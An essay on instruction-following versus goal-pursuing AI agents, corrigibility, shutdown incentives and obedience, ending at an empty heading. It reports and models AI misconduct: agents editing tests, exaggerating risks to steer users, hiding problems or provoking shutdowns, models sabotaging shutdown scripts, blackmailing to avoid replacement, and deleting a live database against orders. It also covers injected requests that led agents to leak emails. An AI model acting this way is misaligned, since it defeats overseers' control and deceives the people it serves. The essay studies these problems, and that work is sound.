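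An agent that follows a goal chooses the actions that best bring about a fixed outcome. If the outcome is a test suite with no failures, the quickest way to get it may be to edit the failing tests, which is an example of specification gaming. An order to stop doesn't change the outcome the agent is pursuing, so the agent treats the order as an obstacle, like a full disk, and will work around it if it can.

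An agent follows instructions when it does what the current instruction means, stays within that instruction's scope, and adjusts or stops when the principal changes or withdraws it. Such an agent infers that the programmer wants the shop to charge the right prices, so it corrects the rounding. It asks her about the tax rate, because either the test or the code could be out of date. When she types "stop", that instruction replaces the old one, so the agent stops work even if some tests still fail.

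An agent shouldn't ask its user about everything. Suppose a question takes her one minute to answer, and a guess has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and needing 40 minutes to undo. Guessing would take four minutes of her time on average, so the agent should ask. If it is choosing a variable name that she could change in ten seconds, it should just pick one.

### A fixed outcome or a current instruction

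Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen by time $t$, including any instructions, and let $U$ be a score for final outcomes. A goal-follower chooses the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid h_t, a\,\right]$$

$U$ never changes, so an instruction matters only as evidence about what will happen next. Suppose $U$ is 1 if the suite passes by six o'clock and 0 otherwise. If the agent carries on after "stop", the suite will pass with probability 0.9 unless the programmer shuts the program down first, and if the agent stops, the suite won't pass. Even if the chance of a shutdown is 50%, the expected value of $U$ is 0.45 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. The agent might stop if it expected her to restart it after lunch, but only because stopping would then help the suite pass.

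An instruction-follower chooses an action that satisfies

$$a_t \in F(i_t, c_t)$$

where $i_t$ is the instruction in force, $c_t$ is the context, and $F$ is the set of actions that carry out what the instruction means in that context. After "stop", the set shrinks to halting and perhaps leaving a note about unfinished work. The agent never compares 0.45 with zero.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the ideal similarly. The agent checks whether each available action follows the instructions, rather than "maximizing its instruction-following over time". He compares it to a person who won't lie now even if her refusal will lead her to tell five lies later. Likewise, if the programmer tells the agent to install an update that will make it ignore tomorrow's instructions, it should warn her, then install the update if she still wants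 it.

Yudkowsky and others have argued that powerful agents will maximise a single consistent utility function, because an agent that doesn't can be led through a series of trades that returns it to where it began, only poorer. An agent that follows instructions does seem open to this. If the programmer asks it to convert the code to one library, then to another, then back to the first, the last two conversions achieve nothing. Carlsmith replies that an agent's preferences can change over time without being inconsistent at any one moment, and that the losses may be too small to matter much. The programmer may also accept an occasional wasted conversion in exchange for being able to change her mind.

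Having a utility function doesn't distinguish an agent that follows a goal from one that follows instructions. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), reward functions can encode any desired behaviour, though they may have to depend on more than the current state. For example, a function could give 1 to every history in which each action fitted the instruction in force at the time, and 0 to every other history. This function describes an instruction-follower exactly, but only someone who already knows the instructions can use it to predict what the agent will do.

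### Maximising fulfilled instructions

A small change to that function produces a very different agent. Suppose the agent's goal is to have fulfilled as many instructions as possible. It may behave like an instruction-follower for weeks, but its goal is a fixed outcome, and it can now influence the instructions themselves.

Yudkowsky, in *User maximization*, puts the difference in terms of where the instruction appears in the formula. If instruction $i$ is a constant, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ (its way of choosing actions) that maximises

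$$P(\text{fulfilled} \mid i, \pi)$$

If the instruction is a variable inside the formula, the agent maximises

$$\sum_i P(i \mid \pi)\,P(\text{fulfilled} \mid i, \pi)$$

and can do better by changing which instruction it gets. Suppose the agent can fix a difficult bug with probability 0.6 and tidy up some comments with probability 0.99. If it describes the bug accurately, the programmer asks for the fix 80 per cent of the time and for the tidying otherwise. If it exaggerates the risk of touching that code, she asks for the fix only 10 per cent of the time. The chances that it fulfils her instruction are

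$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.99 \approx 0.68 \quad \text{(accurate)}$$

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.95 \quad \text{(exaggerated)}$$

So the agent exaggerates. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky expects any AI that takes instructions to have an incentive like this unless its designers specifically prevent it.

How the agent treats the programmer depends on the details of its score. If the score is the number of instructions fulfilled, the agent gains by getting her to split one job into fifty instructions. If the score is the share of instructions fulfilled, and the agent has completed nine out of nine, a new instruction can only lower the score, so the agent gains by making itself hard to reach.

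Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of language-model agents, describes a related problem in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. An agent that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to avoid receiving a new one, because an agent told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone gives it a different goal. Herd proposes ranking the next instruction above the current task. The agent would then have a reason to avoid shutdown, because no instructions arrive afterward, so he adds a standing order, ranked higher still, to shut down when told. He concedes that the ranked list feels like "a clumsy hack".

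An agent that only checks whether each action fits the current instruction has no such incentives, because it gives no score to future instructions. But it also has no separate reason to stay reachable. Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* gives the example of an employee who turns off his phone so that his boss can't interrupt his plans. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) A sensible reading of almost any instruction excludes becoming unreachable in this way, so the set $F$ has to exclude it too.

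### Wording, intention and interest

An AI that follows instructions has to work out what the programmer means, and someone has to decide how far beyond her words it should look. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could align with and raises a difficulty for each. The table applies these six things to the programmer, who is now working at midnight.

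| Target | What the agent might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Deletes the failing tests | The literal wording can miss what she wanted |
| Expressed intentions | Corrects the code | She may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Skips the slow tests, because she usually does | Many different preferences fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
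| Informed preferences | Ignores the rounding bug, because her company will scrap the feature tomorrow | A rational, well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | Locks the files so that she gets some sleep | What is good for her may wrong someone else |
| Values | Refuses to help if the shop cheats its customers | People disagree about values, and somebody has to choose |

Gabriel uses "instructions" to mean the literal wording. Instruction-following as defined here is closer to what he calls expressed intentions. An agent needs to know a good deal about people's preferences and values to recognise an intention, since nobody lists everything they want left alone. But the agent can use that knowledge to interpret an order without treating the knowledge as permission to do whatever it thinks is best for the person who gave the order.

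He thinks alignment should go beyond intentions, and favours principles that combine some direction by the user with limits on what the AI may do, such as a rule against harming others. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) similarly describes instructions and intentions as a possible stepping stone towards values that a society has agreed on. Choices aren't a safe substitute for instructions or intentions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice.

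### When an agent may refuse

Tallinn and Ngo worry about the targets further down Gabriel's list because the human is no longer the authority on them. An AI that aims at the programmer's interests may conclude that it understands them better than she does, and then hide information from her or disobey her. They propose a principle of deference, under which developers should be wary of designing AIs that do what their principals have explicitly forbidden.

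The principle deliberately treats orders not to act differently from orders to act. If the programmer writes "don't touch the payments code", the agent leaves that code alone, even if it is certain the bug is there, but it may decline if she writes "delete the sales records before the tax inspection". Tallinn and Ngo think it plausible that an aligned AI should sometimes refuse to act, particularly when an order is illegal or unethical.

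One reason for the asymmetry is that a refusal usually leaves people about where they would have been without the agent. The programmer can still delete the records herself, or ask a colleague. If the agent overrides a prohibition, its judgement replaces hers, and she may not find out until the damage is done. The principle also covers an instruction to stop, since that is a prohibition too.

This justification is weaker when the agent has already changed something. If it has taken the shop offline to install an update and then refuses an order to bring it back, the refusal does harm. The distinction between orders and prohibitions can also depend on wording, since "keep the shop online" and "don't take the shop offline" mean nearly the same thing. And a malicious principal can exploit the agent's deference to prohibitions, as when a programmer tells it not to warn anyone about stolen card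 numbers. The principle therefore protects mainly against an AI that is mistaken about what is best, and much less against a person who means harm.

### The case for aiming at instructions

Herd argues that developers should expect to build general AI that follows instructions, and that this is safer than trying to give it good values. He compares such an AI to an employee who does what the boss means and checks first. An employee told to increase sales of one product doesn't do it by taking customers from another. The employee also brings the boss several plans for opening a European division before spending the budget, because each plan rules out different options.

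Developers who want an AI that follows instructions don't have to decide what is good for everyone before they start. They can question the AI about its plans and correct it as it becomes more capable, so a fairly good first attempt might be enough. This depends on the AI answering honestly and improving slowly enough for people to notice mistakes. Good goals alone don't offer the same opportunity, according to an argument quoted in the discussion of *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, because an AI that isn't constrained to obey would have no reason to let people remove what they regarded as mistakes in its goals.

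Carlsmith also argues that if a very powerful AI pursues a single long-term outcome as hard as it can, a slightly wrong outcome may be disastrous. An instruction-follower can have odd or imperfect motives and still be safe, as long as it reliably rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. It only has to reject them in the situations it actually meets.

A commenter on Herd's essay thought most people would pay for an AI that did what they asked, but few would pay for one that worked on whatever was best for humanity. In his later essay, Herd was less confident that instruction-following would be easy to achieve, but more confident that developers would try it.

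### Misuse, long tasks and conflicting orders

An AI that follows instructions is only as safe as the people who give them. Herd considers this one of the two largest problems with his own proposal, because people can give foolish or malicious instructions, and the danger grows as more people control powerful systems. Training an AI to follow instructions more strictly could also make it more obedient to people who have no right to command it, including anyone who finds a prompt that gets past its restrictions.

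Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. A commenter on the later essay compared this training to a reflex and argued that a list of forbidden actions could never cover all the ways one person's request might hurt others. In the commenter's view, an AI would have to weigh those effects, which would require something like human values. Herd agreed that an AI would need a good grasp of human values, and suggested sending doubtful requests up a chain of reviewers. They seem to disagree mostly about how much weight values should get when they conflict with an order.

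Long tasks raise a different objection. If the programmer says "keep the test suite passing until December", the agent has to pursue an outcome for months, and it begins to look as if it is following a goal. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) argues more generally that any system capable of hard tasks will approximately choose actions for their consequences.

Carlsmith accepts that people will want AIs to pursue long-term outcomes, but thinks it matters why the AIs do it. An agent that keeps the test suite passing because the programmer asked has no reason of its own to continue once she withdraws the request, and another copy of the same model may be working on something else. He also notes that companies want results over years, so they have little reason to build an AI that cares about the whole future.

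He concedes that this leaves a real tension. Someone who tells an AI to make money without breaking the law has forbidden some of the ways to make money, and an AI that searches hard for profit will keep finding them. If the programmer forbids the agent to edit the tests, it may instead change the file that determines which tests run. The longer the task, the more chances it has. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions before December, cheating would be the easiest way to keep the suite passing, and that the agent gives in once in a thousand times, independently. The chance that it cheats at least once is

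$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Herd also considers one failure in a thousand far too many, although he hopes the software around a model could catch some of the failures.

Instructions can conflict even when one person gives them all. The programmer may say "don't touch the payments code" on Monday and "get the suite passing by noon" on Tuesday, when the only remaining bug is in the payments code. An agent that always followed the latest instruction would edit that code, though she probably forgot what she said on Monday. The agent should ask her. If she doesn't answer by noon, the principle of deference favours leaving the test failing, since an agent shouldn't break a prohibition to carry out an order. Conflicts between principals are harder, because the agent must also decide whose instruction to follow.

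### What training leaves open

Tallinn and Ngo explain why rewarding a model whenever it carries out an instruction may not produce an instruction-follower. They imagine training an AI in a virtual world full of traps that would disable it. A disabled AI can't finish its task, so training teaches it to avoid the traps. It may avoid them only to finish its task, or it may have learned to care about survival for its own sake. Both versions earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favour one over the other.

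The test-suite agent has the same ambiguity. If nobody changes an instruction during training, an agent whose goal is to pass tests and one that follows instructions may behave identically in every run. Training can also reward cheating that goes unnoticed. Tallinn and Ngo cite an AI that people rewarded for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

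AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several rival hypotheses about which goals training produces. One is that an AI ends up with the goals people wrote down for it, including those in direct instructions.

To address the traps, Tallinn and Ngo suggest ordering the AI to walk into some of them and rewarding it for doing so. An AI that valued survival for its own sake would then score worse. A developer can use the same idea to test the coding agent.

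| Test | Goal is passing tests | Goal is fulfilled instructions | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer says "stop" halfway through | Carries on if it can | Probably stops, since that is easy to fulfil | Stops |
| She says "make test 14 fail" | Resists, or repairs the test later | Complies | Complies |
| Its report affects what she asks for next | Steers her towards more work on the tests | Steers her towards easy work | Describes the options accurately |
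| It can mute new messages | Mutes them if they interrupt the work | Mutes them if they are likely to be hard | Leaves them on |

A developer who tested only the orders in the top two rows could mistake an agent that maximises the number of instructions it fulfils for one that simply follows instructions. To tell them apart, she has to give the agent a chance to influence the instructions it receives.

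Suppose she thinks an agent is equally likely to be after passing tests or to be an instruction-follower. Ten thousand runs in which both would do the same thing leave her estimate at 50 per cent. Now she says "stop" halfway through a task. If an instruction-follower would stop 99 per cent of the time and the other agent 20 per cent, and the agent stops, the probability that it is an instruction-follower rises to

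$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

After three independent tests with the same result, the probability is over 0.99. But, as with an agent testing its successor, the tests are worthless if the goal-follower recognises them and behaves well until they are over.

The most important tests may also be unsafe to run. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes situations in which developers can safely watch an AI misbehave from those in which they could lose control if it did. An agent that obeys an order to stop in a sealed test environment may never have had a chance to refuse successfully. If it later runs the company's servers, where it could block the order, the developers have to rely on it behaving as it did in the test. Carlsmith thinks this isn't hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, even though the friend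 has never had a good opportunity, and developers can test an AI in far more situations than anyone could test a friend. But they have much less experience of how AIs behave in new situations than of how people do, and an AI might be trying to mislead them.

Tallinn and Ngo would continue the training after release, with users reporting when an AI misunderstood them or acted without being asked. They would also penalise help that users liked but hadn't requested. Users can judge whether an action was within the task much more easily than they can judge its long-term consequences.

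### Predicting each kind of agent

If a programmer has correctly identified the goal an agent is following, she can predict the outcome more easily than the method, as with any planner. For example, she can expect 200 tests to pass, but she may not foresee that the agent will edit the tests or ignore her when she tells it to stop.

An agent that follows instructions, like a delegate, lets its user predict what it will work on, what it will leave alone and when it will stop, though not each edit. A vague instruction leaves the agent more to interpret, which fits Yagubyan's finding that vague requests made agents' function calls less consistent. An agent that asks clarifying questions reduces this uncertainty before it acts, which is another reason to want one.

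Much of what an instruction-following agent does over a month depends on what people tell it to do. Herd points out that even an AI somewhat more intelligent than people couldn't foresee its own future instructions, because they depend on how the world changes. The programmer knows her own plans, so she can predict the agent's behaviour better than her colleague or a regulator can. She loses some of that advantage if the agent maximises the number of instructions it fulfils, since her next request may depend on what it chose to tell her.

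Real models may not fit any of these descriptions neatly. Herd notes that developers train them to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and these aims can conflict. He expects the models' behavior to become harder to predict once agents can remember their own conclusions about what their goals mean. For example, an agent that stopped when told to in March might have concluded by June that it doesn't have to obey some orders to stop.

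## What obedience requires

An obedient agent acts, stops or changes what it is doing as a legitimate principal instructs, even when this prevents it from completing its current task. However well it does everything else, an agent that concludes it may ignore some orders to stop is no longer obedient.

Suppose a dental practice asks an agent to move its patient records to a new database overnight. The agent starts three subordinates, each of which copies some of the tables. At 2 a.m. the practice manager notices that appointments are vanishing from the website, and she orders the agent to stop. To obey her, the agent has to meet six conditions:

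1. It identifies its legitimate principal. The manager may stop the transfer, but a line in a patient's file that reads "delete all records" has no authority.
2. It understands the order, which covers the copying but probably not the website.
3. It ranks conflicting orders. The owner of the practice had asked for the job to be finished by eight.
4. It stops, although this leaves the job unfinished.
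5. It neither prevents the order nor causes it. It doesn't hide the missing appointments from the manager, or break something so that she will call a halt.
6. It passes these properties on to its subordinates, since otherwise they will go on copying.

An agent can meet most of these conditions and still fail one. In the peer-preservation experiments, nobody was trying to shut down the models being tested, but the models still "defied their instructions", as the researchers put it (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

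### Whose orders count

Human agents already have a legal duty of obedience. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that American law requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and follow its principal's lawful instructions. An agent with several principals needs informed consent from all of them. The law treats each relationship as one between two parties, but an AI agent doesn't fit this pattern because several parties influence what it does. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer writes the software around it and a user types the request.

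A model also has trouble telling who is giving an order, because instructions, messages and documents all reach it as text. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails, with bank and medical details, after someone other than the owner claimed that a request was urgent. Better identification wouldn't have helped in another case, where an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before doing what a stranger asked, but complied without doing so.

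AI companies use written rules to try to settle whose orders an AI should follow. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level and tells its models to follow the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines "root-level" rules, which neither users nor developers can override, with defaults that they can. For example, a root-level rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of him.

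*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, gives the order of precedence as platform, developer, user and guideline. By default, the model ignores instructions in untrusted data, such as the line in the patient's file. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle a conflict, later instructions override earlier ones. If the manager says "leave the billing tables alone" and an hour later "move everything by eight", the first order should probably win because it explicitly mentions the billing tables. The commentary criticizes OpenAI's examples because most of them have obvious answers and so don't show how to decide close cases.

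Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most and users least, but the ranking isn't strict. A business can't remove certain protections for users, and it loses trust if it gives clearly harmful instructions. The constitution gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an order and decline to take part in something it judges wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction.

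OpenAI's ranking probably makes it easier to predict whose instructions the model will follow when they conflict, while Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgement in unlisted cases. Both companies want to avoid what Syed and colleagues call a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. A corrigible agent defers only to legitimate principals. Syed and colleagues consider designing an agent that is corrigible without being submissive an unsolved problem, and add that people have to decide whose interests come first.

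### Why a bonus for shutting down fails

An agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped even when it knows exactly who may stop it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a goal that would remove this reason. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only subordinates and successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. A corrigible agent should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it.

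The obvious approach is to give the agent a bonus for shutting down. Suppose finishing the transfer is worth 10, and the agent gets a bonus $c$ if the manager presses the button and it shuts down. She will press it with probability 0.3. By making an effort that costs 1, the agent can hide the missing appointments, which lowers the probability to 0.1. For the same cost, it can take down the whole website, which raises the probability to 0.8. The expected values are

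$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3c = 7 + 0.3c \quad \text{(do neither)}$$

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c \quad \text{(hide the problem)}$$

$$0.2 \times 9 + 0.8c = 1.8 + 0.8c \quad \text{(provoke a shutdown)}$$

The agent does best by hiding the problem if $c$ is below 5.5, and by provoking a shutdown if $c$ is above 10.4. A bonus of 10 makes the agent leave the button alone, but only while its prospects stay the same. If it discovers that the transfer is worth 20, it again does best by hiding the problem, and if it discovers that the transfer is worth only 5, it does best by taking down the website.

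Soares and colleagues prove that this happens for any manipulation of this kind, even one that requires the agent to give something up. The agent gains by preventing the press if the bonus is low enough, and by causing it if the bonus is high enough. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people would press it. *The Shutdown Problem* proves three related theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press even when they have to give something up to do so.

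In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considers the danger of provoked shutdowns less serious and proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such a system escaped human control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button and do nothing else. That could make it safer than a system that escaped with some other goal, but people would still have to stop it from threatening them to get the button pressed.

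A more refined method, due to Armstrong, keeps adjusting the bonus. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal score and $U_S$ its score for shutting down properly. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that takes action $a$ and then sees the button pressed receives $U_S$ plus

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

The agent then expects the same total whether or not the manager presses the button, so it won't give up even 0.01 to change the odds. Researchers call this utility indifference.

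Unfortunately, it also removes the agent's reason to control its subordinates. Suppose making them obey a stop command would lower the agent's utility by 0.01. If the agent skips this step and they carry on after a shutdown, $U_S$ falls by 1,000, but $f$ rises by 1,000 to compensate. The agent therefore skips the step, because it expects a utility of 10 if it does and 9.99 if it doesn't.

Another flaw in the method is that the agent acts as though nobody will ever press the button. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent therefore arranges to be shut down whenever it gets bad news, which in this case is tails.

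Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deceiving people would work. An agent with something to gain from deception would look for a method the penalty didn't cover. They concluded that no satisfactory solution existed, even for this simplified problem.

### The off-switch game

An agent might have a better reason to accept shutdown if it treated a stop order as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

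Suppose the dental practice's agent finds two files that seem to belong to the same patient. Merging them is worth +10 with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 they belong to different people, and merging them is worth −12. Acting at once has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$$

If the agent proposes the merger to a manager who never makes mistakes, she allows it when it is good and switches the agent off when it is bad, which is worth 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth

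$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The agent gains 4.8 by leaving the off switch alone, even if no programmer adds a bonus for doing so. It gains because the human will only stop it from taking actions that would work against its own objective.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever kind of case it is. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1 - e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 12 = 6 - 10.8e$$

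This is more than 1.2 only if $e$ is below about 0.44. If she chose by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.6, so the agent would do better to ignore her.

The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose it finds matching dates of birth and becomes 95 per cent sure that the merger is good. Acting is now worth 8.9 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10.1e$, so the agent should defer only if the manager is wrong less than about 6 per cent of the time. If the agent becomes certain, it has no reason to defer to a manager who ever makes mistakes.

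Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies to get it to defer more, because this makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many options.

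In the game, the agent can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself. It would also lose its reason to defer if it regarded a shutdown as a random event.

### The case against complete obedience

People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers its owner's preferences from the orders and acts on those preferences. If the second robot's models are correct, it does at least as well as the first on average, and better unless the owner always gives the best order. In the paper's simulations, the second robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the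 best choice.

The result depends on a correct model of the owner. Suppose the practice manager cares about speed, accuracy and privacy, but the agent's model of her includes only speed and accuracy. She orders the agent to send the records by an encrypted route that is slower and no more accurate. According to the model, this can't be the best choice, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and uses the faster route.

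In the simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the owner's concerns was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant concerns to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward including too many concerns rather than too few.

They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its model would have led it to obey an owner's first order. If the model would have led it to disobey a noticeable share of these first orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should stay obedient. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience."

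Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an agent can fail to defer to a person when the error is in the agent's own goal. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The person loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, and she can expect to lose overall however she gives her orders.

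An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to respond to it. The agent is uncertain which of two values is right but certain of the faulty formula that produced them, so it learns nothing useful from an order to stop. When Carey instead made the agent stop automatically on command, the person could order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average gain of 0.9. Even this failed if the agent could avoid the situations in which the button worked. Under a simple version of utility indifference, the agent would avoid them for a trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's hardware.

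The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether an agent's readiness to ignore some shutdown orders is desirable or a flaw. That probably depends on whether mistaken orders or mistaken refusals are more likely and do more harm. If the manager stops a sound transfer, she usually delays it by a night, but if a faulty agent ignores her order, the practice may lose its patients' records. The agent can't rely on its own goal to decide whether to obey, because that goal may be wrong. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified part of the system, so that it works even if the rest contains errors.

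### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its single top-level goal, an approach that doesn't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) sets out a research plan for doing this with large language models. The agent would move the dental records only because the manager had asked it to, as part of keeping her in control of what it does. It would have no separate goal of finishing the transfer that could conflict with an order to stop. Even if it were certain she was mistaken, it would tell her so and then stop.

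The proposal avoids the trade-off between two scores that undermined the shutdown bonus. It also gives the agent a reason to build subordinates that stop when the manager tells them to, because subordinates that ignored her would reduce her control.

The system must represent who its principal is and what that person wants. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* proposes comparing several ways to provide this information, including the conversation so far, a written prompt, changes to the model's weights and an external memory. The choice affects security as well as performance, because anyone who can edit an external memory may be able to take control of an agent that looks up its principal there. The training examples would come partly from people and partly from language models that follow written principles of corrigibility.

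This is a plan for experiments, and it doesn't show that training can produce such a goal. The goal could also go wrong. An agent that tried to maximise the manager's opportunities to correct it might wake her every ten minutes to ask whether she wanted to change anything. If she were stealing patients' data, an agent with no other goal would have little reason to refuse to help her.

### Tests of shutdown

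In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a similar test to find out why.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the model has to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. After the third request, a notice warns that the next one will shut the machine down. If the model makes the fourth request, it can't submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made the fourth request immediately. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

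| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes the model seem more defiant than it was, because the other runs included harmless reactions such as trying to submit the answers early. With the advance warning, though, the model did try to disable or rename the shutdown script in some of the 16 per cent of runs where it failed to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs under each of the two clearest sets of instructions. All three models also complied whenever the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

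Google DeepMind concluded that unclear priorities explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One researcher compared this to an escape room, where a player might mistake a warning that the game is about to end for another clue.

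Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's. Even a perfect score in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an agent service would ignore about 3,000 of every million stop orders.

Much of the dispute is about what the test was meant to show. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the worry, because shutdown gets in the way of nearly any task. A model that works this out afresh each time could resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive. (Palisade's researchers also think that a drive to finish tasks explains much of the behaviour.) A defender of the study replied that a goal taken from the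 instructions is much less dangerous than one the model brings to every task, because people can add a rule that shutdown comes first. The critic doubted that people could write such a rule for every harmful shortcut.

Another commenter thought the advance warning was clear enough. If a teacher tells a pupil to take a quiz but to give up his pen if someone asks, the pupil has no good excuse for hiding it. The test provides little evidence that models want to survive, but it shows that they can fail to stop after a fairly plain instruction.

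Evidence from other tests is less reassuring. Another comment quotes an experiment by Anthropic in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, even though nobody had given them a goal and their replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

### Staying within scope

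An agent can also disobey by doing something its principal has forbidden, even when no one is trying to shut it down. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, and it deleted his live database anyway. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

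Lemkin's order was a prohibition, the kind of order an agent has least excuse to override. But it was only text, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Separating the databases protects a customer even if the agent misreads or ignores a similar order. A single case doesn't show how common these failures are, particularly since people are much more likely to report a deleted database than one that an agent left alone.

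In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Without the failure rate or the details of the tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the model misunderstood its limits or ignored them. Clearer instructions would help mainly with misunderstanding. They might have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents often knew they were out of scope.

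### Whether markets reward obedience

Some people expect companies to solve these problems because disobedient agents are bad products. They argue that customers won't keep paying for an agent that deletes their databases, so developers will either make their agents obedient or fail so publicly that everyone knows the problem remains. Replit's quick response fits this argument, as does OpenAI's decision to give up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it presumably expected to make money from.

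The usual reply is that customers punish only disobedience that they notice and that costs them something. Suppose the users of a booking agent rate each job out of 5. A job done within the rules earns a 4. If the agent breaks a rule to finish faster, it earns a 5 when the user doesn't notice and a 0 when she does. If users notice a share $d$ of the violations, breaking the rule earns an average of

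$$5(1 - d)$$

The disobedient agent's average rating is above 4 whenever users notice fewer than one violation in five. If they notice one in 50, it averages 4.9. A company that chose between two versions of its agent by their ratings would then release the disobedient one, even if nobody there wanted an agent that breaks rules.

Developers can raise $d$ by keeping detailed logs and checking a sample of jobs themselves. That works less well when the violation benefits the user and harms someone else. For example, an agent might work out how a bank's fraud checks operate and arrange its user's payments to get past them, although nobody asked it to. The user sees only that his payments go through without delay, so he has no reason to complain or switch to another agent.

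## What truthful reporting requires

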